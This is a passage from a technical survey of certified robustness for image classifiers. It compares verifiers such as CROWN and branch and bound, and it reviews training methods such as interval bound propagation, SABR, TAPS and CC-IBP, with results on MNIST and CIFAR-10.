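On the MNIST network, the true robust accuracy for these 200 images is between 70.5% and 76.5%, so CROWN's 1.0% was almost entirely due to the verifier rather than the network. The semidefinite method certified only 43.4%, despite taking more than 20 hours per image, because its relaxation was too loose.

The CROWN column also suggests that the gains from semidefinite verification on CIFAR-10 were smaller than they looked. CROWN certifies 21.5% of images on the adversarially trained 20,000-neuron network, while the linear program in Dathathri and colleagues' comparison certified 2.2%. A linear program that starts from the same neuron ranges can't do worse than CROWN, so their program probably started from looser ranges. But on the MNIST network at 0.3, their linear program certified 0.2%, close to CROWN's 1.0%.

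### Larger networks and newer verifiers

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that every branch-and-bound verifier, including theirs, was limited to relatively small networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 6% of images are undecided for the adversarially trained network with 10,000 neurons, and 18.5% for the one with 20,000. About 72% are undecided for the CNN7 teacher that De Palma tested with a newer branch-and-bound verifier.

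CNN7 has at least five times as many weights as the 20,000-neuron network. The training recipes also differ, so size may not explain the whole increase. But adversarial training alone can't explain it, because all three networks were adversarially trained.

The semidefinite approach has advanced too, but mainly for a different threat model, which measures perturbations by their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines some of the tightness of a semidefinite relaxation with the speed of linear bounds, and works on networks with more than 65,000 neurons. For a network with one neuron and n inputs, its bounds can be up to √n times tighter than those from ordinary bound propagation.

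Its results aren't comparable with the ones above. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. A certificate for that radius covers the whole per-pixel box, but one for a smaller radius leaves out the corners, where many attacks end up.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of verifiers' speed and scalability in which the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. This annual competition is a better guide to which verifier is strongest than to how many images it can certify. A total score over such varied problems can't be converted into a certified accuracy for an adversarially trained CNN7, so De Palma's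 test remains the more direct evidence.

### Radius and time limit

At larger radii, an exact solver can run out of time even on a tiny network. In experiments by Salman and colleagues on networks with only 200 ReLUs, the difference between accuracy under PGD and the exact solver's certified accuracy was 1.6 percentage points at a radius of 0.03, 5.3 at 0.05 and 18.5 at 0.1. Nearly all of the difference at 0.1 comes from images on which the solver timed out.

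Extra time helps much less than a better relaxation or a smaller network. On three CIFAR-10 benchmark networks, β-CROWN solved more than 90% of the problems within 10 seconds each, so extending the limit to an hour could add less than 10 percentage points. If each neuron that needs splitting doubles the number of cases, doubling the time limit lets the verifier split only one more neuron. For the adversarially trained CNN7 at 2/255, a somewhat longer run would probably leave most of the 72 points undecided, even if the network is robust on many of those images.

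## Training on interval bounds

Verifiers that can certify small adversarially trained networks mostly fail on one as large as CNN7. The alternative is to train the network on the bounds that a verifier will later compute. Gowal and colleagues did this successfully in 2018 with interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives the loosest bounds in common use, and most leading methods since then have built on their work.

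### Bounds as a centre and a radius

For a linear layer, it is quicker to store each interval as a centre c and a radius r, which is half the interval's width, than as a lowest and a highest value. If the layer has weights W and constants b, then

new centre = W·c + b

new radius = |W|·r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. This takes two matrix products instead of four. A ReLU needs the end points again, l = c − r and u = c + r, and acts on each of them:

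new interval = [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

In the two-neuron example from the first section, the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The number entering A has centre 0.5 and radius 1, so A lies between 0 and 1.5, with centre and radius 0.75. B lies between 0 and 0.5, with centre and radius 0.25. The margin 0.1 + A − B therefore has centre 0.6 and radius 1, and its lower bound is −0.4, as before. The radii of A and B add even though the margin subtracts B, because |W| drops the minus sign.

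Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's, by merging this subtraction with the last layer's weights. Suppose the correct class scores h + 0.2 and a rival scores h, where h is a neuron between 0 and 1. If we bound the scores separately, the correct one could be as low as 0.2 and the rival as high as 1, so the margin's lower bound is −0.8. If we subtract first, h cancels and the margin is exactly 0.2.

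### The loss and its schedule

This procedure gives lower bounds, m₁ to m₉, on the nine margins. The worst-case loss is the cross-entropy that the network would have if every margin sat at its lower bound at once:

worst-case loss = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m₉))

If this loss is below ln 2, every term in the sum is below 1, so every margin bound is positive and the image is certified. The bounds consist of products, sums and ReLUs, so ordinary gradient descent can lower the loss.

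The full training loss is a weighted sum of the loss on the clean image and the worst-case loss:

κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1, which is standard training, and gradually lower it to 1/2. They also raise the radius from 0 to its target during training. Their results were worse without this gradual increase in radius, which they call necessary. The final training radius can exceed the test radius. Their best MNIST networks for test radii of 0.2 and 0.3 were both trained at 0.4.

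The method takes little compute. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with Madry's method using seven attack steps.

### IBP against Madry's method and Wong and Kolter's

The main alternative among provable methods, which Wong and Kolter introduced in 2017, trains on bounds from a linear relaxation. Finding the lowest margin under such a relaxation is a linear program, and any feasible solution to its dual gives a valid bound, so Wong and Kolter used a formula to choose a dual solution instead of solving for the best one. In the comparison below, Gowal and colleagues used a faster 2018 version, which estimates some of the bounds by random projection. It still took two minutes per pass through the MNIST data.

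The table gives percentages of the full test sets. Gowal and colleagues used the same PGD attack and exact solver as for their standard networks. The last column gives the share of test images that interval bounds certify without the solver, which they report only for IBP.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified | By intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Madry | 99.41 | 98.66 | – | – |
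| | Wong and Kolter | 98.92 | 97.11 | 96.99 | – |
| | IBP | 98.94 | 97.89 | 97.77 | 97.08 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Madry | 99.30 | 97.61 | – | – |
| | Wong and Kolter | 96.78 | 93.07 | 92.73 | – |
| | IBP | 98.34 | 96.10 | 95.52 | 95.47 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Madry | 99.30 | 96.27 | – | – |
| | Wong and Kolter | 86.48 | 73.84 | 73.08 | – |
| | IBP | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 | 91.79 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Madry | 99.30 | 94.48 | – | – |
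| | IBP | 98.34 | 89.66 | 85.12 | 84.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Madry | 84.46 | 57.99 | – | – |
| | Wong and Kolter | 63.99 | 54.89 | 50.04 | – |
| | IBP | 70.16 | 54.91 | 50.02 | 44.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry | 79.67 | 24.05 | – | – |
| | Wong and Kolter | 28.97 | 21.86 | 20.79 | – |
| | IBP | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 | 31.56 |

Within the time limit, Gowal and colleagues couldn't prove anything about the networks trained by Madry's method. IBP's advantage over Wong and Kolter's method grows with the radius. On MNIST, it is less than one percentage point of certified accuracy at radius 0.1 and 19 points at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two methods tie at 2/255, but Wong and colleagues had published a network with 53.89% certified accuracy at that radius, which was better than IBP's result.

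Some of IBP's lead may come from network size. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs but couldn't scale Wong and Kolter's method beyond 47,000. They also picked the training radius that gave the best certified result on the test images, which slightly inflates every method's results. For the original 2017 version of Wong and Kolter's method, they cite only a result on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. At a radius of 0.01, it certified 59.33% of images, compared with 62.40% for IBP.

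The last column shows how much training tightened the interval bounds. These bounds prove almost nothing about a network with no special training, but on five of these six IBP networks they come within 0.7 points of an exact solver's result. On the sixth, trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the solver certifies almost six points more.

Training on interval bounds takes little compute, so Gowal and colleagues could also train on ImageNet64, which has 1,000 classes. At a radius of 1/255, their network had 15.96% clean accuracy and 6.13% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy is well above the 0.1% that a network would get by always giving the same answer, but Madry's method reached 48.48% on clean images and 29.97% under attack.

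### Switching neurons off

The two-neuron margin gives a small picture of what this loss changes. Put an adjustable weight w on its second neuron:

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − w · ReLU(x − 0.5)

With w = 1 this is the original margin. The second ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5, so the interval lower bound is 0.1 − 0.5w, and training raises it by shrinking w. This doesn't change the clean loss, because the second neuron is off at the unmodified input x = 0. When w reaches 0, the lower bound has risen from −0.4 to 0.1, the true minimum, and intervals can certify the image.

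Without the second neuron, though, the margin no longer levels off at 1.1 once x passes 0.5. It keeps climbing and reaches 1.6 at x = 1. A network with one hidden layer needs a second neuron, with a weight of the opposite sign, to flatten the slope created by the first. The nested network in the first section levels off and has exact interval bounds, but it needs a second hidden layer, so gradient descent can't turn this network into that one.

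Training can also remove the neuron by moving its threshold. If the second ReLU is ReLU(x − c), its highest value in the box is 1 − c, and the bound on the margin increases with c. At c = 1 the neuron is off everywhere in the box.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found that, throughout full-sized networks, training on interval bounds favours ReLU neurons that are always off. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, its output interval has width u − l when the neuron is always on, u when it is unstable, and zero when it is always off. An always-off neuron therefore adds no looseness to later layers. The bias towards such neurons was strong in CNN7 on CIFAR-10, and it was worse when the radius rose quickly. A neuron contributes nothing to classification and passes no gradient while it is off, so training struggles to reactivate one that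 is off for nearly every image.

Their remedy was to use batch normalisation in every layer, whereas earlier certified networks had used it in some layers or none. This standard technique rescales the numbers entering each neuron to a stable mean and spread. With IBP, it also moves the middle of each neuron's interval towards zero, which makes it harder for an entire layer to drift into the off state.

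Shi and colleagues also explained why IBP needs such a gradual schedule. In a network with random starting weights, each layer multiplies the average interval width by

(n/2) · (average size of a weight)

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. With a common choice of starting weights this comes to √n/4, which is 45 for the largest layer in their experiments, where n was 32,768. A few such layers can make the bounds far too wide to train on. They chose smaller starting weights, with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

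With these changes and an extra penalty early in training, IBP reached 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 passes for an earlier method. CTBENCH's carefully tuned IBP network is only 0.3 points better, so plain interval training seems to have been close to its limit on CNN7 by 2021.

### Measuring what intervals lose

A network can have good bounds because its intervals have zero width, or because the weights of the neurons that stay active combine so that interval arithmetic loses little precision. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) introduced a measure of the second property, called propagation tightness, in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*.

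In a network of two linear layers with no ReLUs, the combined weights are W₂W₁, so for an input box of radius r, the smallest box that contains the outputs has radius |W₂W₁|·r. Interval arithmetic takes the absolute value of each layer's weights before multiplying, which gives a radius of |W₂|·|W₁|·r. Propagation tightness is the first radius divided by the second. It is 1 when the interval bounds are exact and close to 0 when they are very loose.

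For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues fix each neuron in the state it has at the unmodified image, remove the neurons that are off, and compute the ratio for the linear network that remains. In the two-neuron example at x = 0.8, both neurons are on. Their slopes cancel, so the true radius is 0, while the interval radius is twice the input radius. The tightness is therefore 0, and it becomes 1 if we set w to 0.

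This measure does not account for neurons that switch on or off inside the box. At x = 0 only A is on, so the tightness is 1, even though interval bounds over the whole range from −1 to 1 are too loose to prove anything. Mao and colleagues tested how much this matters by computing the exact ratio for small MNIST networks trained at a radius of 0.05. The local measure was off by at most 0.5% up to that radius and by 2.2% at 0.1. This suggests that the measure is reasonably accurate for networks with few unstable neurons, but the test covered only small networks.

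Interval bounds are exact on a two-layer linear network if, for each input and output, all paths between them through the hidden neurons have effects of the same sign, so that none cancel. This severely restricts the signs of the combined weights. If these weights form a 10 by 10 matrix and every weight in the network is non-zero, only 19 of the matrix's 100 signs can vary freely, and these determine the rest.

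Random weights largely cancel, so interval bounds are loose at the start of training. Mao and colleagues proved that their initial tightness falls as the inverse square root of a layer's width, to about 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons, and exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights doesn't change tightness. The starting weights that Shi and colleagues chose therefore keep the intervals narrow, but training has to make them more accurate.

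The table gives measurements for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. SABR computes interval bounds for only a small part of the box.

| Radius | Training | Clean | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 81.2 | 0.001 | – |
| | SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| | IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| | SABR | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| | IBP | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

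At a radius of 2/255, the interval box is about a thousand times as wide as necessary on the PGD-trained network, but only a quarter wider than necessary on the IBP network. When Mao and colleagues trained a smaller network at many radii, tightness under IBP rose with the radius to 0.98, while PGD training hardly changed it at any radius. This is direct evidence that adversarial training has little effect on the tightness that makes interval proofs possible.

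A network can be certifiable without high tightness. The SABR network at 2/255 has less than a quarter of the IBP network's tightness but a higher certified accuracy, because the verifier, MN-BaB, can make up for looser intervals. COLT, which trains without interval bounds, has a published certified accuracy of 60.7% at this radius, and Mao and colleagues also measured its tightness, at 0.009. In their experiments across radii, IBP training gave lower certified accuracy than the alternatives at 0.005 and below, and higher from 0.01 upwards. At the smaller radii, it restricted the network more than the proofs required.

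Tightness also matters when choosing a network. With IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, while it kept rising slightly as networks got wider. This fits the theory that adding depth reduces tightness far more than adding width. On test images, doubling CNN7's width raised IBP's certified accuracy only from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255, although Mao and colleagues describe the improvement as holding in all settings.

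### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Training on tighter bounds usually doesn't produce better networks, even though loose bounds restrict a network so much. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks on five kinds of bound in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

IBP is one of several relaxations used to bound a network's outputs. Another, hBox, uses intervals for unstable neurons but treats stable ones exactly. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, and is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. CROWN uses the usual upper line and a lower line of slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. CROWN-IBP is faster because it finds each hidden neuron's range with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final margins. Its running time therefore grows linearly with the network's depth instead of quadratically.

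Jovanović and colleagues scored the precision of each kind of bound on one MNIST network with standard training. They plotted the share of images that the bounds certified at each radius and measured the area under the curve. The last two columns of the table show the certified accuracy, in percent, of networks trained and certified with the same bounds.

| Bounds | Precision | Continuous | Sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
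|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2 | Out of memory |

Even the worst of these is far better than no certified training. A PGD-trained MNIST network of the same design had 91.0% accuracy under attack at 0.3, but the best of the five bounds certified only 11.9% of images.

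The fault lies in the training process. On any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. With the best possible weights for each, hBox must therefore certify at least as many images as IBP, but gradient descent on the hBox loss fails to find such weights. The argument is less strict for the other three kinds of bound, because they are usually, but not always, tighter than IBP.

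### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. Take a neuron with an adjustable constant t,

1 + ReLU(x + t), for x between −1 and 1

whose true minimum is 1 as long as t is at most 1. When t is just below 0, the ReLU's input reaches further below zero than above it, so CROWN uses the lower line of slope 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. When t is just above 0, CROWN switches to the line of slope 1, and the bound becomes t, which is almost 0. A training step that moves t from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore makes the bound collapse from 1 to 0.01. The gradient at −0.01 is zero and gives no warning. Intervals give 1 on both sides.

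The hBox bounds jump when a neuron becomes stable. The difference of two identical neurons, ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(x + t), is always 0, but its lower bound under hBox falls towards −2 as t approaches 1. At t = 1 both neurons become stable, so hBox treats them exactly and the bound jumps to 0.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated a curve the bound traces as training shifts the weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear when the first layer's weights move along a line. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope of each upper line is u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and every later layer multiplies and adds such ratios. Jovanović and colleagues bound the degree of the resulting expression, and their limit comes to 5.4 billion for five layers of 100 neurons. This is a worst case, but their plots for real networks show a bumpy curve for DeepZ, on which gradient descent got stuck below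 the level it reached with intervals.

The table fits this account loosely. IBP is the only bound with both good properties, and it comes first in both columns. But CROWN-IBP lacks both and still beats DeepZ, which lacks only one. CROWN-IBP also narrowly beat IBP on one of the two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. This comparison can't separate the causes, because the five kinds of bound differ in several ways at once.

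In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues loosened interval bounds by adding a fixed amount to each end of every neuron's range. They compared this with versions that added a smaller amount, which kept the bounds tighter but jumped as the weights changed. With one setting of the looseness on MNIST, the smooth version certified 73.4% of images. A version with few jumps certified 78.3%, because its extra precision outweighed the harm from the jumps. A version with very many jumps certified only 11.3%, which is what a network gets by giving the same answer for every image, so jumps can ruin training even when the bounds are tighter.

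They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but none of the repaired versions beat IBP. For example, forcing CROWN to use one fixed lower line removed one kind of jump but introduced another and loosened the bounds.

One way around the problem is to use tight bounds only at the start of training. The CROWN-IBP training method begins with a loss computed from the CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually shifts to the plain interval loss. It often outperforms IBP. In CTBENCH, the gain on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was about one point.

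### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight bounds and changed the loss instead. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to all the weights:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of loss(θ + noise)

The noise follows a normal distribution, and averaging over it turns a jump into a slope. In the example with the constant t, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average bound of about 0.54 at t = 0, halfway down a steep but continuous descent from 1. The gradient now reflects the drop before t reaches it. Balauca and colleagues proved that the smoothed loss is always continuous and that its local minima are shallower.

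The amount of noise matters. On one small network, a standard deviation of 0.000001 left the CROWN loss as rough as before, 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues tried two estimates. The first, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights, measures the loss after adding each one and after subtracting it, and steps in the directions that lowered the loss. It needs no gradients, so it works with any bounds, but it is slow. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for a three-layer network, verified with MN-BaB.

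| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

The left half uses the same strong verifier for every network and still shows the puzzle, so certifying each network with its own training bounds does not explain it. In the right half, the tighter bounds do better at every radius, which supports the view that a rough loss limits them. PGPE is less convincing as a practical method, since ordinary IBP remains the best of the four at the larger radii. It is a crude optimiser, with only 256 samples per step for a network with far more weights, and it makes IBP worse everywhere.

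The second estimate, RGS, averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it can miss jumps altogether. In the example, the bound's gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so the average at t = 0 is 0.5. This suggests that raising t helps, but the true slope of the smoothed bound there is about −3.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't provably follow the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps.

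RGS works well in practice at small radii. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS certified 54.91% of images, compared with 45.36% for IBP. But CROWN with ordinary gradients already certified 53.16%, so most of that gain came without smoothing. Whether intervals train better than tighter bounds evidently depends on the setting. At a small radius and with more layers, tight bounds can beat intervals by a wide margin without smoothing, which fits Gowal and colleagues' experience that Wong and Kolter's method did best at small radii. On MNIST at 0.1, smoothing accounts for nearly all of the improvement. IBP certified 95.82%, CROWN 95.95% and CROWN with RGS 97.15%.

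With a wider five-layer network of 1.25 million weights, CROWN with RGS certified 59.34% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. That is three points more than CTBENCH's IBP result for CNN7, which has 17 million weights. Balauca and colleagues couldn't train CNN7 this way because CROWN's bounds take too much computation at that size even without RGS, which doubles the work. CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, also a CNN7, certified more images than either, and its training used only interval bounds and an attack.

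## Losses that combine attacks and bounds

Plain interval training was close to its limit on CNN7 by 2021, and tighter bounds were hard to train on. The methods that have since overtaken it still use interval bounds, but only for part of the training loss. An attack supplies the rest. The attack's loss is never above the worst loss in the box and the interval loss is never below it, so a training loss can lie anywhere between the two:

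attack's loss ≤ training loss ≤ interval loss

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) calls a family of losses expressive if increasing a single weight α from 0 to 1 raises the loss continuously from the attack's loss to the interval loss.

For the two-neuron margin from the first section, m(x) = 0.1 + A − B, the true worst loss is 0.644. The attack gives a loss of 0.287 if it gets stuck on the flat part above x = 0.5, and the bound gives 0.913.

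### A small box around an attack point

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Certified Training*, computes interval bounds for only a small part of the box. It runs PGD to find a point with a high loss, then places a smaller box of radius λε around that point, where λ is between 0 and 1, shifting it if necessary to fit inside the original box. The training loss is the interval loss over the small box. SABR becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0 and is the same as IBP at λ = 1.

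In the two-neuron example, suppose the attack ends at x = −0.6 and λ is 0.25. The small box then runs from −0.85 to −0.35. Within it, neuron B is off and neuron A's output lies between 0 and 0.15, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.1. This happens to equal the exact minimum margin over the full box, for which interval bounds gave −0.4.

Shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. In the networks that Müller and colleagues measured, most linear layers multiplied the interval width by 10 to 100. A ReLU layer removes some of this width, and when most neurons are off, it removes a larger share from narrow intervals than wide ones. For example, a ReLU whose input interval is centred at −1 outputs zero if the interval's radius is 0.5, but anything from 0 to 1 if the radius is 2. Müller and colleagues proved that when negative centres are more common than positive ones,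 the average output width grows faster than the input width.

Training with smaller boxes also switches off fewer neurons. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.9% of the SABR network's ReLUs were on for an unmodified image, compared with 26.2% for IBP and 36.5% for PGD training. Müller and colleagues computed interval bounds over the full box. A verifier that relied on these bounds would have to treat 65.5% of the PGD-trained network's neurons as unstable, compared with 3.67% for SABR and 1.18% for IBP. CTBENCH gave no interval-based count for adversarially trained networks.

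SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy at this radius, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for the best IBP result that Müller and colleagues cite.

### Bounds for the first layers and an attack on the rest

Interval bounds lose precision with every layer, so TAPS, introduced by Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, computes them only for the first part of the network. This gives a box of possible values for the neurons at the end of that part. TAPS then runs PGD inside the box to search for the lowest margins that the remaining layers can produce.

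Suppose some earlier layers feed the two-neuron network, and interval bounds put their output x between −1 and 1, although real images only produce values between −0.4 and 0.4. Continuing with intervals would give a margin of −0.4. TAPS instead runs an attack over the range from −1 to 1, which finds a margin of 0.1 if it succeeds. The true minimum over real images is 0.2, at x = −0.4. TAPS underestimates the margin here because it searches values that no image produces. It can also overestimate the margin when its attack misses the lowest point, so the two errors partly cancel.

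TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class and combines the lowest margins it finds, m₁ to m₉, in the same formula as IBP:

TAPS loss = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m₉))

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, a single attack on the overall loss made training collapse when only one ReLU layer came after the split. With separate attacks, the same design certified 93.62% of images.

Training also has to pass gradients back to the bounds from the first part of the network, but an attack's end point has no well-defined gradient with respect to the box it searched. Mao and colleagues therefore defined a rule for each neuron at the split. If the attack point lies at the lower end of the neuron's interval, the lower bound receives the whole gradient. Its share falls steadily to zero as the point moves to the middle, and the upper bound's share then rises steadily from zero to the whole gradient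 at the upper end. An older method, COLT, also attacked a box inside the network but did not pass gradients from the attack back to the bounds, so it trained the network in stages, which took almost two days for a four-layer network.

The full training loss multiplies the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, so an image contributes little if either loss is small. STAPS replaces the interval part of TAPS with SABR's small box.

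### Averaging losses or margins

De Palma and colleagues tried much simpler combinations. Each of their methods runs an attack and computes interval bounds over the full box, and then mixes the results using the weight α:

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · attack's loss + α · interval loss

CC-IBP: the loss computed from (1 − α) · attack's margins + α · interval margins

Exp-IBP: (attack's loss)^(1 − α) · (interval loss)^α

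The same α can produce very different losses in these formulas. Suppose there is one rival class, the attack finds a margin of 2.25, and the interval bound is −100. The attack's loss is then 0.10 and the interval loss is 100. With α = 0.01, the training loss is 1.10 for MTL-IBP, 0.26 for CC-IBP and 0.11 for Exp-IBP. De Palma and colleagues proved that with cross-entropy, the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses never exceed the MTL-IBP loss at the same α. Their best networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 accordingly used an α of 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

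Despite their differences, the methods reach similar accuracies. At 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.09% clean and 63.78% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 80.11% and 63.24%, and Exp-IBP 80.61% and 61.65%. The published STAPS result was 79.76% and 62.98%. CC-IBP took about 5 hours to train and STAPS about 39, although on different hardware.

Careful tuning seems to matter more than the formula for the loss. On TinyImageNet, Müller and colleagues reported 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy for SABR with λ = 0.4. De Palma and colleagues retrained SABR with λ = 0.01 and a stronger ℓ1 penalty, and it reached 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy, within about half a point of CC-IBP.

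De Palma et al. conclude that expressiveness is essential for the best results. The evidence is stronger at large radii than at small ones. IBP-R, which adds a penalty on loose bounds to adversarial training, is not expressive by their definition. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it certifies 27.55% of images, compared with 35.27% for CC-IBP. But when they retrained both on TinyImageNet at 1/255, IBP-R certified an average of 25.95% and CC-IBP 26.45%, with overlapping error ranges.

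### Why the training loss proves nothing

An upper bound on an image's worst loss certifies the image if the bound is below ln 2, or about 0.69. A mixed loss below 0.69 is not enough, because the worst loss may be higher. If the attack on the two-neuron example gets stuck at a loss of 0.287, MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 gives (0.287 + 0.913)/2 = 0.600, but the interval loss of 0.913 is too high to certify the image.

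SABR can also underestimate the worst loss. If its attack gets stuck at x = 0.8 and λ is 0.25, the small box runs from 0.5 to 1. The interval bound there is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437, well below the true worst loss of 0.644. SABR's loss for this small box would be the same even if the network misclassified inputs near x = −0.9, because they lie outside it.

MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP compute a valid interval bound for the whole box, but training with a small α hardly tightens it. The CC-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 0.00% with interval bounds alone. Taking the better of interval and CROWN bounds raises this to 52.37%, and branch and bound with up to 30 minutes per image raises it to 63.78%.

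At 8/255, where the best α was 0.5, interval bounds alone certify 34.02% of images and branch and bound certifies 35.27%. The larger radius leaves more neurons unstable, so branch and bound can compensate for less of the looseness in the bounds, and more of the tightening has to happen during training.

### Lowering the weight on the bound

De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with many values of α and tested them on the first 1,000 test images. Clean accuracy rose steadily as α fell. Certified accuracy under branch and bound could rise at first, because a less restricted network classifies more images correctly, and then fall, because the network's bounds eventually become too loose for the verifier.

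Over the useful range of α, the first effect changes certified accuracy at 2/255 by about eight points. CTBENCH's IBP network, which is equivalent to α = 1, reaches 55.99%, while CC-IBP with α = 0.01 reaches about 64%. The next table gives results for still smaller α on the full test set, with up to 600 seconds of verification per image. For SABR, α is λ.

| Radius | Training | α | Clean | Certified |
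|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95 | 63.70 |
| | | 0.003 | 81.93 | 61.12 |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26 | 63.33 |
| | | 0.003 | 79.86 | 62.43 |
| | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69 | 63.33 |
| | | 0.003 | 81.48 | 60.01 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.45 | 35.29 |
| | | 0.5 | 53.62 | 35.11 |
| | SABR | 0.7 | 51.95 | 35.01 |
| | | 0.4 | 57.23 | 33.47 |

None of these weights is low enough to make certified accuracy collapse. Mao and colleagues went further with TAPS on MNIST at 0.3. They increased the TAPS loss's share of the gradient and finally removed the IBP loss.

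| Weight on TAPS relative to IBP | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Verification time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| 15 | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS gradient only | 98.0 | 94.00 | 45.00 | 569.7 |
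| TAPS loss alone | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

Certified accuracy peaks at a weight of 5 and then falls by 76 points, while accuracy under attack stays between 93% and 95%. The networks at the bottom of the table therefore seem about as robust as the others, but the verifier can prove robustness for far fewer images. The last four rows cover only the images the verifier could process in two days, about 200 for the bottom row. These smaller samples make the exact figures uncertain but can't explain so large a fall.

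When Müller and colleagues reduced λ from 1, the share of certified images began to fall sooner with weaker verifiers. The share certified with interval bounds dropped quickly, even though training used interval bounds. A linear relaxation showed a slower decline, but its share never rose despite the higher clean accuracy. Only branch and bound certified more images at first than it had at λ = 1.

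### Estimating the worst loss more accurately

Müller and colleagues attribute their gains to a better estimate of the worst loss, as do Mao and colleagues in the TAPS paper. Training restricts the network too much if it overestimates this loss and too little if it underestimates it, so an accurate estimate should give the best balance. Mao and colleagues computed the exact worst losses on a small MNIST network with a mixed-integer solver and found that TAPS estimated them more closely than IBP, PGD or SABR.

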